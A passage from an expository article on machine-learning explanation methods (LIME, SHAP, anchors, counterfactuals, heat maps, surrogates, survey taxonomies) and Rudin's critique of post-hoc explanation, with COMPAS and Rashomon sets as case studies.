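In the "free prize" example, this fixes the intercept at 0.1 and makes the two coefficients add up to 0.8. If the coefficient of "free" is a, that of "prize" is 0.8 − a. The linear model then differs from the filter's output by 0.3 − a for "free" alone and by a − 0.6 for "prize" alone. Both one-word messages have a weight of ½, so the squared error is smallest at a = 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6.

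| Method | "free" | "prize" | Linear model's output for "free prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weights from the worked example | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.867 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.825 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

LIME with equal weights gives the same coefficients as Kernel SHAP only because the message has two words. Suppose a filter outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is ⅓, but equal weights give each word a coefficient of ¼, so the coefficients add up to ¾ instead of the filter's output of 1.

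Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's kernel is chosen arbitrarily, so its explanations violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Their alternative, Kernel SHAP, uses a different kernel, but its linear model is wrong by 0.15 on each one-word message, more than twice the error in LIME's worked example. Its kernel also isn't local in LIME's sense. With ten features, it gives a copy that keeps only one feature the same weight as a copy that loses only one, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five.

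With many features, Kernel SHAP has to sample combinations of them, so its values vary from run to run. For random forests and boosted trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly, but it needs access to the trees, not just their outputs.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Every Shapley method needs a way to fill in absent features, because a loan model needs some number for age even though a message can simply omit a word. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares the options.

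The simplest baseline is a fixed value, such as zero. In one example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1, although the model and the person are the same.

Most methods instead average over many replacement values. Marginal filling takes the absent features from randomly chosen rows of the data, regardless of the features that are present. Conditional filling draws only values that fit those features, so a tall person gets a plausible weight.

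Marginal and conditional filling can give different answers about which features matter at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. Marginal filling credits the whole difference of 0.5 to the first feature. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25, because learning that the second is 1 reveals that the first is also 1.

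Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used marginal filling as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is the correct choice, since the aim is to explain what a program does with its inputs, not how those inputs are related in the world. But marginal filling creates impossible cases, as LIME's sampling does, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can make the results misleading when features are highly correlated. Yet the analysts in its study gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that goes further and draws every absent feature independently.

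Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional filling depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with marginal filling than with conditional filling. This experiment confirms what the definition implies, because for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average.

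Their second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling shares the credit with the rest of the group, so it recovered more of the 40 genes. This helps a biologist looking for genes to test, but it would mislead a loan applicant who wants to know what the lender's model used.

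Marginal filling is therefore better for explaining a black box's own calculation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees a prediction, whatever the values of the features outside the rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018) because readers of a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to. For example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "not bad", which could mislead a reader into thinking "not" is also positive in "not good". The anchor for "not bad" is both words together, so it clearly doesn't apply to "not good".

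Precision and coverage measure the quality of an anchor, and both are estimated on altered copies of the input. Among the copies that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same prediction as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues require it to be at least 95 per cent. Precision is therefore a kind of fidelity, measured only where the rule applies. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule.

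Suppose the spam filter blocks messages whose spam probability is above 0.5, and each altered copy of "free prize" has a 50 per cent chance of keeping each word. The rule "contains 'free'" has a precision of 50 per cent, because the filter blocks those copies only if they also contain "prize". The rule "contains 'free' and 'prize'" has a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 25 per cent, so it is the anchor.

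Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses most of its queries on candidates whose ranking is still uncertain. Among the rules that reach the required precision with high confidence, it returns the one with the highest coverage. For text, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default code chooses the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

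In a loan model, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For one applicant, the anchor for "good loan" combined a credit score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

An anchor may cover very few cases. For neural networks, the average anchor covered 16.6 per cent of test cases in the loan data but only 1.1 per cent in data on released prisoners. Anchors are especially narrow near the boundary between two classes. One model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor listed nine of his twelve recorded features. A reader could learn little from this anchor except that the case was borderline.

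An anchor also can't show what happens when its conditions aren't met. For example, the anchor "free" and "prize" doesn't show whether the filter would block a message with only one of those words.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. The applicant can act on this without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

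To find a counterfactual, they search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and add up the results. The division puts income and age on a comparable scale. The distance also favours changes to a few features over small changes to many, which makes the explanation shorter.

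The choice of distance can greatly affect the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distances, the search produced impossible earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, it changed exam scores without changing the earlier grades.

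For Black students, the search also changed race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. For white students, the search changed only the exam score, although the network was the same. A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may therefore still have influenced the decision.

Rudin objects that the smallest change isn't necessarily the easiest one. Suppose a refused applicant could get the loan by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. If the median absolute deviations are £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so earning more counts as the smaller change. But an applicant with savings might find it easier to pay off £4,000 of debt. Rudin points out that lenders would need to know how difficult each change would be for each person. That is hard to find out, and the difficulty may change as the person tries, for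 example if a pay rise proves harder to get than expected.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. This answers much of the objection, because applicants can choose using what they know about their own lives, but it works only if at least one counterfactual is something they can do. The method also treats features as independent. Someone who changes jobs to earn more may lose credit for years with the same employer and so still be refused the loan.

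Gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature, make the search for counterfactuals efficient for neural networks. Some methods don't need them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists several that work on any model, such as DiCE and FACE. With images, the smallest change that makes a network relabel a photograph is often too slight for a person to see, so it explains little. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before people could rely on them.

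### Heat maps for images

A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, but this requires access to the network itself, not just its outputs.

A gradient measures only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from black to half brightness and then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, so the pixel seems irrelevant, although turning it black would lower the score to 0.

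Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′, often entirely black, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes steadily from the baseline to the original. In the example, the average gradient is 1, so the pixel gets the full score of 1. The scores for all pixels add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Sarpong and Commey note that the formula is related to the Shapley value, but it introduces features continuously and together instead of one at a time.

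The result depends on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with a model that multiplies two features. For the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct, but for different comparisons. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network recognises an animal by its black nose.

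Even a heat map that locates the important pixels correctly can't show what the network does with them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute", so the maps don't explain why the network chooses one label over the other. Rudin also criticises papers that show a map only for the correct label, since readers then can't see when a wrong label produces nearly the same map.

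### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence curves show how a model's average output changes with one feature. The curve's value at an income of £30,000 is the model's average output when every person's income in the data is set to £30,000 and their other features are left alone. Repeating this for other incomes gives the whole curve. This is marginal filling with a single feature held fixed, so it can also create impossible cases.

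Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids most of these cases by changing each row only slightly. It divides the feature's range into intervals. For the rows in each interval, it sets the feature to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, and averages the difference in the model's output. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve.

Suppose income and savings are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are always equal in the data, and the black box multiplies them. The partial dependence curve for income is a straight line that rises by 0.05 with each tenth of the range, because average savings are 0.5. The ALE curve rises by only 0.005 over the first tenth but by 0.095 over the last, because it uses only people with incomes in each tenth, and their savings rise with their incomes. The partial dependence curve is straight only because it includes combinations that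 don't exist in the data, such as a high income with no savings.

Both curves are averages, so they can't show that a feature affects people differently. If a higher income raises the score for half the people at every income level and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, both curves will be flat. An auditor could then conclude that the model doesn't use income, even though every prediction depends on it.

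### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate approximates the black box across all inputs, as TREPAN's decision trees do for neural networks. The developer should measure its fidelity on inputs not used to fit it.

Unlike partial dependence, a surrogate tree can show how features interact, for example that a model counts a large loan against an applicant only if income is low. It also covers every input, whereas an anchor covers only the inputs that meet its conditions.

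The weakness is that one fidelity figure covers the whole model. TREPAN's heart-disease tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of cases, but the tree doesn't show which cases make up the other 5.9 per cent. These may be concentrated in one group of patients, for whom the tree could disagree with the network most of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar argument in the anchors paper: a simple model can't fully capture a complex one, and users will draw wrong conclusions if they don't know where the two differ. A user with access to the black box can check whether it agrees with the tree on a particular case, but if it doesn't, the tree can't explain that prediction.

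## How surveys classify explanation methods

Hundreds of papers propose ways to explain classifiers. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* alone covers about 400 papers. Surveys sort the methods into classes so that, for example, a developer with a random forest and a table of loan records can look up which ones apply. The choice of classes affects which methods look like alternatives to each other and which look unrelated.

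### The four problems of Guidotti and colleagues

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods first by the problem they solve. If a black box already exists, the task is to reconstruct an explanation from its answers, which they call reverse engineering. This covers three problems: explaining the whole model, explaining one outcome, and inspecting the model. If there is no black box, the task is to design an interpretable model (a "transparent box" in their terms).

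| Problem | Takes in | Returns | In symbols | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | A black box and data | A readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs, and an explanation drawn from it | f(b, D) = c, then ε(c) = E | 22 |
| Outcome explanation | A black box, data and one case | A readable model that imitates the black box locally, and an explanation of the one prediction | f(b, D) = c, then ε(b, c, x) = e | 7 |
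| Inspection | A black box and data | A chart, picture or text that shows how the black box behaves | f(b, D) = v | 13 |
| Transparent box design | Data with true answers | A readable model that makes the predictions itself | L(D) = c | 12 |

Here b is the black box, D the data, x the case and c the readable model. Model explanation and outcome explanation both take two steps. LIME, for example, first fits its weighted linear model c, then presents the weights as the explanation e. Inspection produces a picture v directly, without a readable model. Transparent box design has no black box b, so the resulting model can be tested for accuracy but not for fidelity.

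Guidotti and colleagues also sort the methods by type of explanation, type of black box and type of data. They list eight types of explanation: decision trees, rules, feature importance, masks that highlight part of an image or text, sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes (typical examples of a class) and displays of which neurons respond to an input. The categories of black box are neural network, deep neural network, tree ensemble, support vector machine and any model. The categories of data are tables, images, text and any data.

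| Method | Problem | Type of explanation | Black box | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outcome explanation | Feature importance | Any | Any |
| TREPAN's surrogate tree | Model explanation | Decision tree | Neural network | Tables |
| Partial dependence curve | Inspection | Partial dependence plot | Any | Tables |
| Rule list | Transparent box design | Rules | None | Tables |

Models of the same form can solve different problems, depending on the labels they learn from. A rule list learned from true outcomes is a transparent box, but if the same algorithm learns the list from a black box's answers, it is a surrogate and belongs under model explanation. Guidotti and colleagues mention one rule-extraction method, REFNE, that can be used either way. The two lists could look identical, so a reader needs to know which labels the algorithm learned from before treating the rules as the ones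 that decide cases.

The survey also shows that most methods in 2018 worked only on particular kinds of data or classifiers. Of the 22 methods for explaining a whole model, 21 worked only on tabular data. Of the seven for explaining one outcome, five highlighted parts of an image or text for deep neural networks, and the other two, including LIME, worked on any classifier. Guidotti and colleagues point out that classifiers process images and text as lists of numbers, so a tree or rule list based on those numbers would be hard to read.

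The definitions suit surrogate models better than other methods. A heat map can't take an input and return a prediction, so it isn't a model c that imitates the black box, yet the survey puts several heat-map methods under outcome explanation. It puts integrated gradients, which also scores the pixels behind a single prediction, under inspection. Counterfactuals have no class of their own. One method in the survey finds changes to a case that would turn a random forest's negative prediction positive, which is effectively a counterfactual. The survey lists it under model explanation as a form of feature importance.

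### Other ways to divide the methods

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) focus on deep neural networks and classify explanations by what they describe. Explanations of processing, such as LIME, surrogate trees, extracted rules and heat maps, describe how a particular input leads to a particular output. Explanations of representation describe what information the network holds and where. For example, researchers gave a simple classifier the output of an inner layer of a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and the classifier could tell bird species apart. The layer must therefore have held detailed information about birds, although this doesn't explain any single prediction. A third class contains networks built to explain themselves. The scheme excludes rule lists learned directly from data, because they aren't neural networks.

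Gilpin and colleagues use broader classes than Guidotti and colleagues, but they also advise on how to test explanations. A surrogate should match the original model's outputs. A claim about what a layer represents should remain true when someone uses the layer for another task. People can judge whether a self-explaining network's explanations are reasonable, though this tests the network and its explanations together. An explanation that seems absurd may be inaccurate, or it may accurately describe an absurd way of deciding.

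*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* separates interpretable models from post-hoc methods, then divides post-hoc methods into six classes: text, visual, local, example-based, simplification (building a simpler model) and feature relevance. The classes overlap because they describe different properties of an explanation. "Local" describes how much of the model the explanation covers, "visual" describes its format, and "simplification" describes how it was made. For example, LIME's explanation of how a photograph was classified is local and visual, measures feature relevance, and comes from a simpler model.

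*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) found this kind of mixture in several of the eleven taxonomies it reviewed. Others sorted methods by how they work, by what they produce, or along several independent dimensions. LIME works by altering inputs, so a taxonomy based on how methods work groups it with other methods that alter inputs. A taxonomy based on results could put it under either surrogate models or feature importance. Speith suggests sorting by how methods work for people who develop them, and by results for people who need to choose one. Sorting along independent dimensions gives the best overview and avoids forcing a method into a single class, but the number of dimensions can become large, and one of the eleven papers proposes more than 30.

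Bodria and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2018 survey, reorganize its scheme by type of data and then by type of explanation. For tables, the main types are feature importance, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals. For images, heat maps replace feature importance, and concept attribution replaces rules. In concept attribution, a user collects pictures of a concept such as stripes, and the method measures how much that concept affects the prediction "zebra". For text, the types are highlighted words, attention scores (which show how strongly the network relates words to each other), prototypes and counterfactuals. This order is convenient for users, who know their data before they know anything about explanation methods. The new scheme also gives counterfactuals their own class, which the 2018 scheme did not.

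### Shared distinctions and conflicting labels

So many taxonomies now exist that *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) is a survey of surveys. Speith compared eleven taxonomies and found only three distinctions that recur throughout them: interpretable models versus post-hoc explanation, model-agnostic versus model-specific methods, and local versus global explanations. Guidotti and colleagues, Bodria and colleagues, and the *Methods Overview* chapter of Molnar's textbook use all three. According to Bodria and colleagues, another early survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), makes at least the first two. Gilpin and colleagues use a different scheme, but they also separate networks built to produce their own explanations from explanations of ordinary networks.

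Surveys that distinguish model-agnostic from model-specific methods don't always classify a method the same way. TREPAN needs only a network's outputs, so Guidotti and colleagues mark it as usable on any black box. Bodria and colleagues, in a later survey, call it model-specific because Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks. If "model-agnostic" means needing only inputs and outputs, Guidotti and colleagues are right, and a developer who searches the later survey for model-agnostic methods will wrongly rule out TREPAN.

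Labels can also conflict within a single survey. Bodria and colleagues list layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through a neural network's layers to score the inputs, as model-agnostic in their table of methods for tabular data but as model-specific in their table for images. "Model-specific" is correct because the method needs the network's internal weights. They also describe RISE, which hides random parts of an image and queries the classifier, as model-agnostic in the text but mark it as model-specific in the table.

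Surveys place generalized additive models on both sides of the most basic distinction, between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. These models are usually interpretable and make their own predictions, but Guidotti and colleagues discuss them as a way to explain other models. Bodria and colleagues list one version, the explainable boosting machine, as transparent, and another, in which a small neural network computes each feature's curve, as post-hoc. Guidotti and colleagues also list under transparent box design an early method that explains individual predictions using cooperative game theory, the source of Shapley values, even though they say it works on any black box.

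### What a class leaves out

Methods in the same class can give different explanations of the same prediction. Bodria and colleagues applied several heat-map methods to a photograph of an ice hockey game that a network had labelled "puck". LIME highlighted the ice, two methods highlighted a player's stick, another highlighted the fans and another the player. All of these are post-hoc, local heat-map explanations of an image, so their class provides no basis for choosing between them.

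Bodria and colleagues also benchmarked explanation methods. For tabular data, they trained logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees on census data about income and on German credit data. They tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and LORE, which fits a small decision tree around one case and reads a rule and counterfactuals from it. LIME's fidelity was between 0.96 and 0.999. They measured faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, by removing features and checking whether those with higher scores affected the model's performance more. LIME scored only 0.03 to 0.34. SHAP did better than LIME on the boosted trees for both data sets, scoring 0.36 to 0.44.

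The benchmark also shows why the definitions matter. SHAP doesn't fit a separate local surrogate, so Bodria and colleagues had no surrogate predictions to compare with the black box's. Instead, they trained a classifier on the sum of the SHAP values and measured its fidelity. SHAP's fidelity scores, from 0.61 to 0.91, therefore depend partly on a classifier that isn't part of SHAP.

Surveys rarely classify explanation methods by the people they serve. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* includes the audience in its definition of explainability and lists nine goals with the people who have them. People affected by a decision may want to know whether it was fair, while a data scientist may want to know whether a model will work elsewhere. But the survey classifies methods by technique and type of data, so a reader can't look up which methods suit an applicant who has been refused. Guidotti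 and colleagues consider the user's expertise and available time important, but report that few of the papers they reviewed considered expertise and that none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

Some of the papers used the size of an explanation, such as the number of conditions in its rules, as a rough measure of its difficulty. Guidotti and colleagues point out a problem with this for rule lists. If a list has ten rules with two conditions each, and 90 per cent of cases match the first rule, the total is 20 conditions, but a reader needs to check only two for most cases. The average number of conditions checked per case would be a fairer measure of the effort. However, a rule late in the list applies only if no earlier rule matches, so a reader can't understand it in isolation.

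The 2018 scheme also leaves out two questions about access, because Guidotti and colleagues found too little research on either. The first is whether the person explaining a model can query it freely or has only a fixed set of past decisions. The second is whether that person knows every feature the model uses. For a secret commercial score such as COMPAS, these questions need to be answered before any others. A lender's model, too, may use data about applicants that does not appear on the application form.

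### Explanations that a model writes about itself

A large language model can act as a classifier. A user can ask it whether a message is spam and then ask why. The reply is in plain words and needs no extra software, but it is hard to place in the surveys' schemes. The basic division between interpretable models and post-hoc methods doesn't settle where it belongs, because the language model isn't interpretable and no separate procedure produces the explanation. The reply serves the purpose of an outcome explanation in the scheme of Guidotti and colleagues, but it doesn't meet their definition because it isn't a simpler model that imitates the classifier, so there is no fidelity to measure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* has a class for text explanations, and Gilpin and colleagues have one for networks that explain themselves, which is probably the closest match.

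Gilpin and colleagues describe earlier systems that classified images or answered questions about them and added a sentence beginning with "because". These systems learned to write such sentences from large collections of explanations written by people. One system, which also pointed to the relevant part of the picture, scored well for user trust and the quality of its explanations. But it wrote each explanation after the network had produced its answer, starting from that answer. The explanation could therefore give a good reason for the answer without describing how the network reached it, and scores for trust and quality would not reveal this.

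The same doubt applies when a language model explains its answer afterwards. Even if the model is asked to reason in writing before it answers, the text may omit something that affected the answer.

Users can check some of these explanations by changing the input. Suppose a language model labels "free prize" as spam and gives the word "prize" as the reason. If deleting "prize" changes the label, the explanation has passed one test. If the label stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because "free" might have been enough by itself. A more informative test is to change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the sender's name. If that alone reverses the label, the explanation was incomplete. Such tests can reveal a bad explanation, but they can't prove that an explanation is complete, however many the user runs.

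Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase people's trust with a simplified description whose limits they can't understand, and worse to tune the description to hide undesirable features of the system. This risk is greater with fluent text than with a list of weights, because a list at least looks incomplete.

### What the surveys assume about accuracy

Several surveys state that greater interpretability means lower accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* says in its introduction that there is a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency, and cites another survey as support. Speith calls the trade-off "well-known" and cites three of the eleven taxonomies reviewed in the paper. These citations lead to other surveys, not to experiments that compare interpretable and black-box models.

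Guidotti and colleagues write more cautiously that methods "sometimes" give up accuracy for interpretability. They describe transparent box design as the search for a readable model that is as accurate as a black box, and they say this is the most common aim in the papers they reviewed. The size of any loss in accuracy therefore has to be measured for each task.

Rudin complained that reviews took the trade-off for granted, and the citations in these two surveys support the complaint. In a footnote, Speith acknowledges Rudin's view that, with enough time and expertise, interpretable models can solve most machine-learning problems satisfactorily, and perhaps all of them. But the main text then treats weak performance as the reason such models can't be used for everything.

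Gilpin and colleagues discuss a different trade-off, between how easy an explanation is to understand and how complete it is. They call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Publishing every weight and operation of a neural network would explain it completely. But ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, so nobody could read such an explanation. Any explanation short enough to read has to leave most of this out. A short rule list doesn't have this problem, because the complete model fits on a page and people can read all of it.

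## The case for using interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks post-hoc explanation does harm in high-stakes decisions by making people comfortable with black boxes they don't need. She describes what goes wrong when people rely on an explained black box, and argues that they would lose little by giving it up because an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.

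### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

If an explanation gave the same answer as the black box for every input, it could replace the black box. Rudin concludes that if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity gives a different answer from the black box in one case in ten. She argues that people who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, or the black box behind it.

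This argument holds for global surrogates, which have to give an answer for every input. Explanations that claim less can be exactly true. If a lender tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the lender can check this by running the model once more. The statement covers only one applicant, so it doesn't replace the model. It leaves a lot out, but that does little harm if the reader knows what kind of statement it is.

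People who distrust an explanation can still trust the black box. A hospital, for example, may trust a model because it has done well on thousands of new patients. Querying the black box also shows where a surrogate gives a different answer, but not where it gives the same answer for different reasons. Rudin considers the second problem more important.

### COMPAS and ProPublica's regression

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, using a regression that included race, age, gender, criminal history and later offences. It reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a score that predicted a future crime, and 77 per cent more likely to get one that predicted a future violent crime. Northpointe, the company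 that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

The regression is a surrogate, because it approximates COMPAS's scores using the features the reporters had. Rudin objects that the weight on race belongs to the regression, and that COMPAS may work differently.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found evidence that the COMPAS score does not depend on age in the way its documentation describes. The company's documentation presents the score as a weighted sum in which every year of age lowers the risk by the same amount. People with no criminal record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. Instead, each extra year lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50 and by 0.021 after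 that.

An invented example shows how a straight line for age can create an apparent effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20 and 4 at ages 40 and 60. The data contain three white defendants, aged 20, 40 and 60, and three Black defendants, all aged 20. The best-fitting linear model is

9.33 − 0.1 × age + 0.67 × (1 if the defendant is Black)

This model accounts for 87.5 per cent of the variation in the scores, although the scores don't depend on race. Its straight line for age is too low at 20, and the weight on race makes up the difference because most of the 20-year-olds are Black. If one of the Black defendants were 40 instead, the weight on race would be −0.33. A bend in the age curve therefore makes such an estimate unreliable, but doesn't show that it is too high.

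Rudin and colleagues describe the news organisation's regression as linear in age, but the published version sorted defendants into three age bands, which leaves a similar problem. Scores fall with age within each band, so if the Black defendants in a band are younger on average, the regression attributes part of the effect of age to race. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger overall.

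Rudin and colleagues subtracted the bent age curve from the scores, then predicted what remained with and without race. The typical error of boosted trees was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, so a surrogate that ignored race did almost as well. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, beyond race's connection with age and criminal history. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), also judged that the news report had not shown racial bias in COMPAS.

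This doesn't settle how COMPAS works, because Rudin and colleagues had no data from the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they believed were highly correlated with race. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so much of it may come from questions such as how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage. A score could disadvantage Black defendants through such questions without using race.

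The study also counts against part of Rudin's own argument. Its age curve was inferred from the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company could inspect. Inferring the curve this way is post-hoc explanation, and it revealed a probable fault in the documentation.

Rudin accepts that post-hoc explanations contain information, but she would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She discusses a neural network that read chest X-rays and relied partly on the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment. She writes that even an explained black box would have exposed this flaw. Her dispute with the defenders of post-hoc methods is therefore partly about what people may conclude from a summary. A summary can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, which is enough for an engineer looking for faults, but it can't establish that the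 model relies on nothing else, which a defendant or a court may need to know.

### What explanations leave out

Even a correct explanation can fail to show how the model uses the information, as with the matching heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Rudin adds that a network could produce equally convincing maps even if it were always wrong.

This objection is strongest against heat maps, because counterfactuals and partial dependence curves show how the output responds to a change in the input. A user can combine several such explanations but must then work out how they fit together, whereas a short rule list shows directly how the features act jointly.

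### Facts outside the data, and errors in them

Judges usually know things that a risk score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes received the lowest score. Judges have to combine the charge with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see what was missing. They could also avoid counting a fact twice. A judge who hears that a defendant has lost a job might raise the estimated risk, although the COMPAS score may already reflect the job loss.

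Publishing a list of a black-box model's inputs would solve part of this problem, but the list wouldn't show how much each input matters. If a points system adds one point for two earlier arrests, a judge can at least use that to gauge how much a new fact should count.

Long questionnaires also create more chances for error. COMPAS collects more than 130 answers. If one entry in a hundred were wrong, as Rudin supposes, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 per cent. However, the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues themselves count only 26 questions and two ages as inputs to each of the two recidivism scores. The chance of an error would be 25 per cent with those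 28 entries, compared with 3 per cent with three entries.

This is a good argument for short forms, but it applies equally to a neural network with three inputs and a rule list. An error on a short form may also matter more, because each answer carries more weight. In a California case that Rudin and colleagues describe, someone entered an incomplete criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander.

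An interpretable model makes mistakes easier to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after he had been denied parole. He couldn't prove that the error had affected his score, because the formula was secret. If COMPAS's developer had let him rerun the model with the right answer, he could have proved it without understanding the formula, so his case is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

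### Why accurate simple models might exist

Different models often predict almost equally well on the same data. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

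Here F is a family of models, such as all decision trees of a given depth, and L(f) is the error of model f on the training data. The model f* has the lowest error in the family, and θ is the margin. If the best tree misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and θ is 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 22 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

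Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable one. A million good models could all be uninterpretable, so the claim needs support, and Semenova and colleagues give two reasons for it.

One argument starts from the assumption that the simple models are a random sample from a more complex family. If a share r of the complex family is good and the sample has m members, the chance that none of them is good is about (1 − r)ᵐ. With r = 0.001 and m = 5,000, this is less than 1 per cent. If the sample includes a good model, a developer with enough data can search only the simple family and still find a model nearly as good as the best in the complex one.

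Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody would choose simple models at random. The ratios they measured are also much smaller than the one in this example. Across 38 tabular data sets, using decision trees seven tests deep, even the larger ratios were only about 10⁻³⁹, so a random sample would need around 10³⁹ models to have a reasonable chance of including a good one. With 20 yes/no features, there are at most about 3 × 10¹¹ full trees three tests deep, far fewer than that sample would need.

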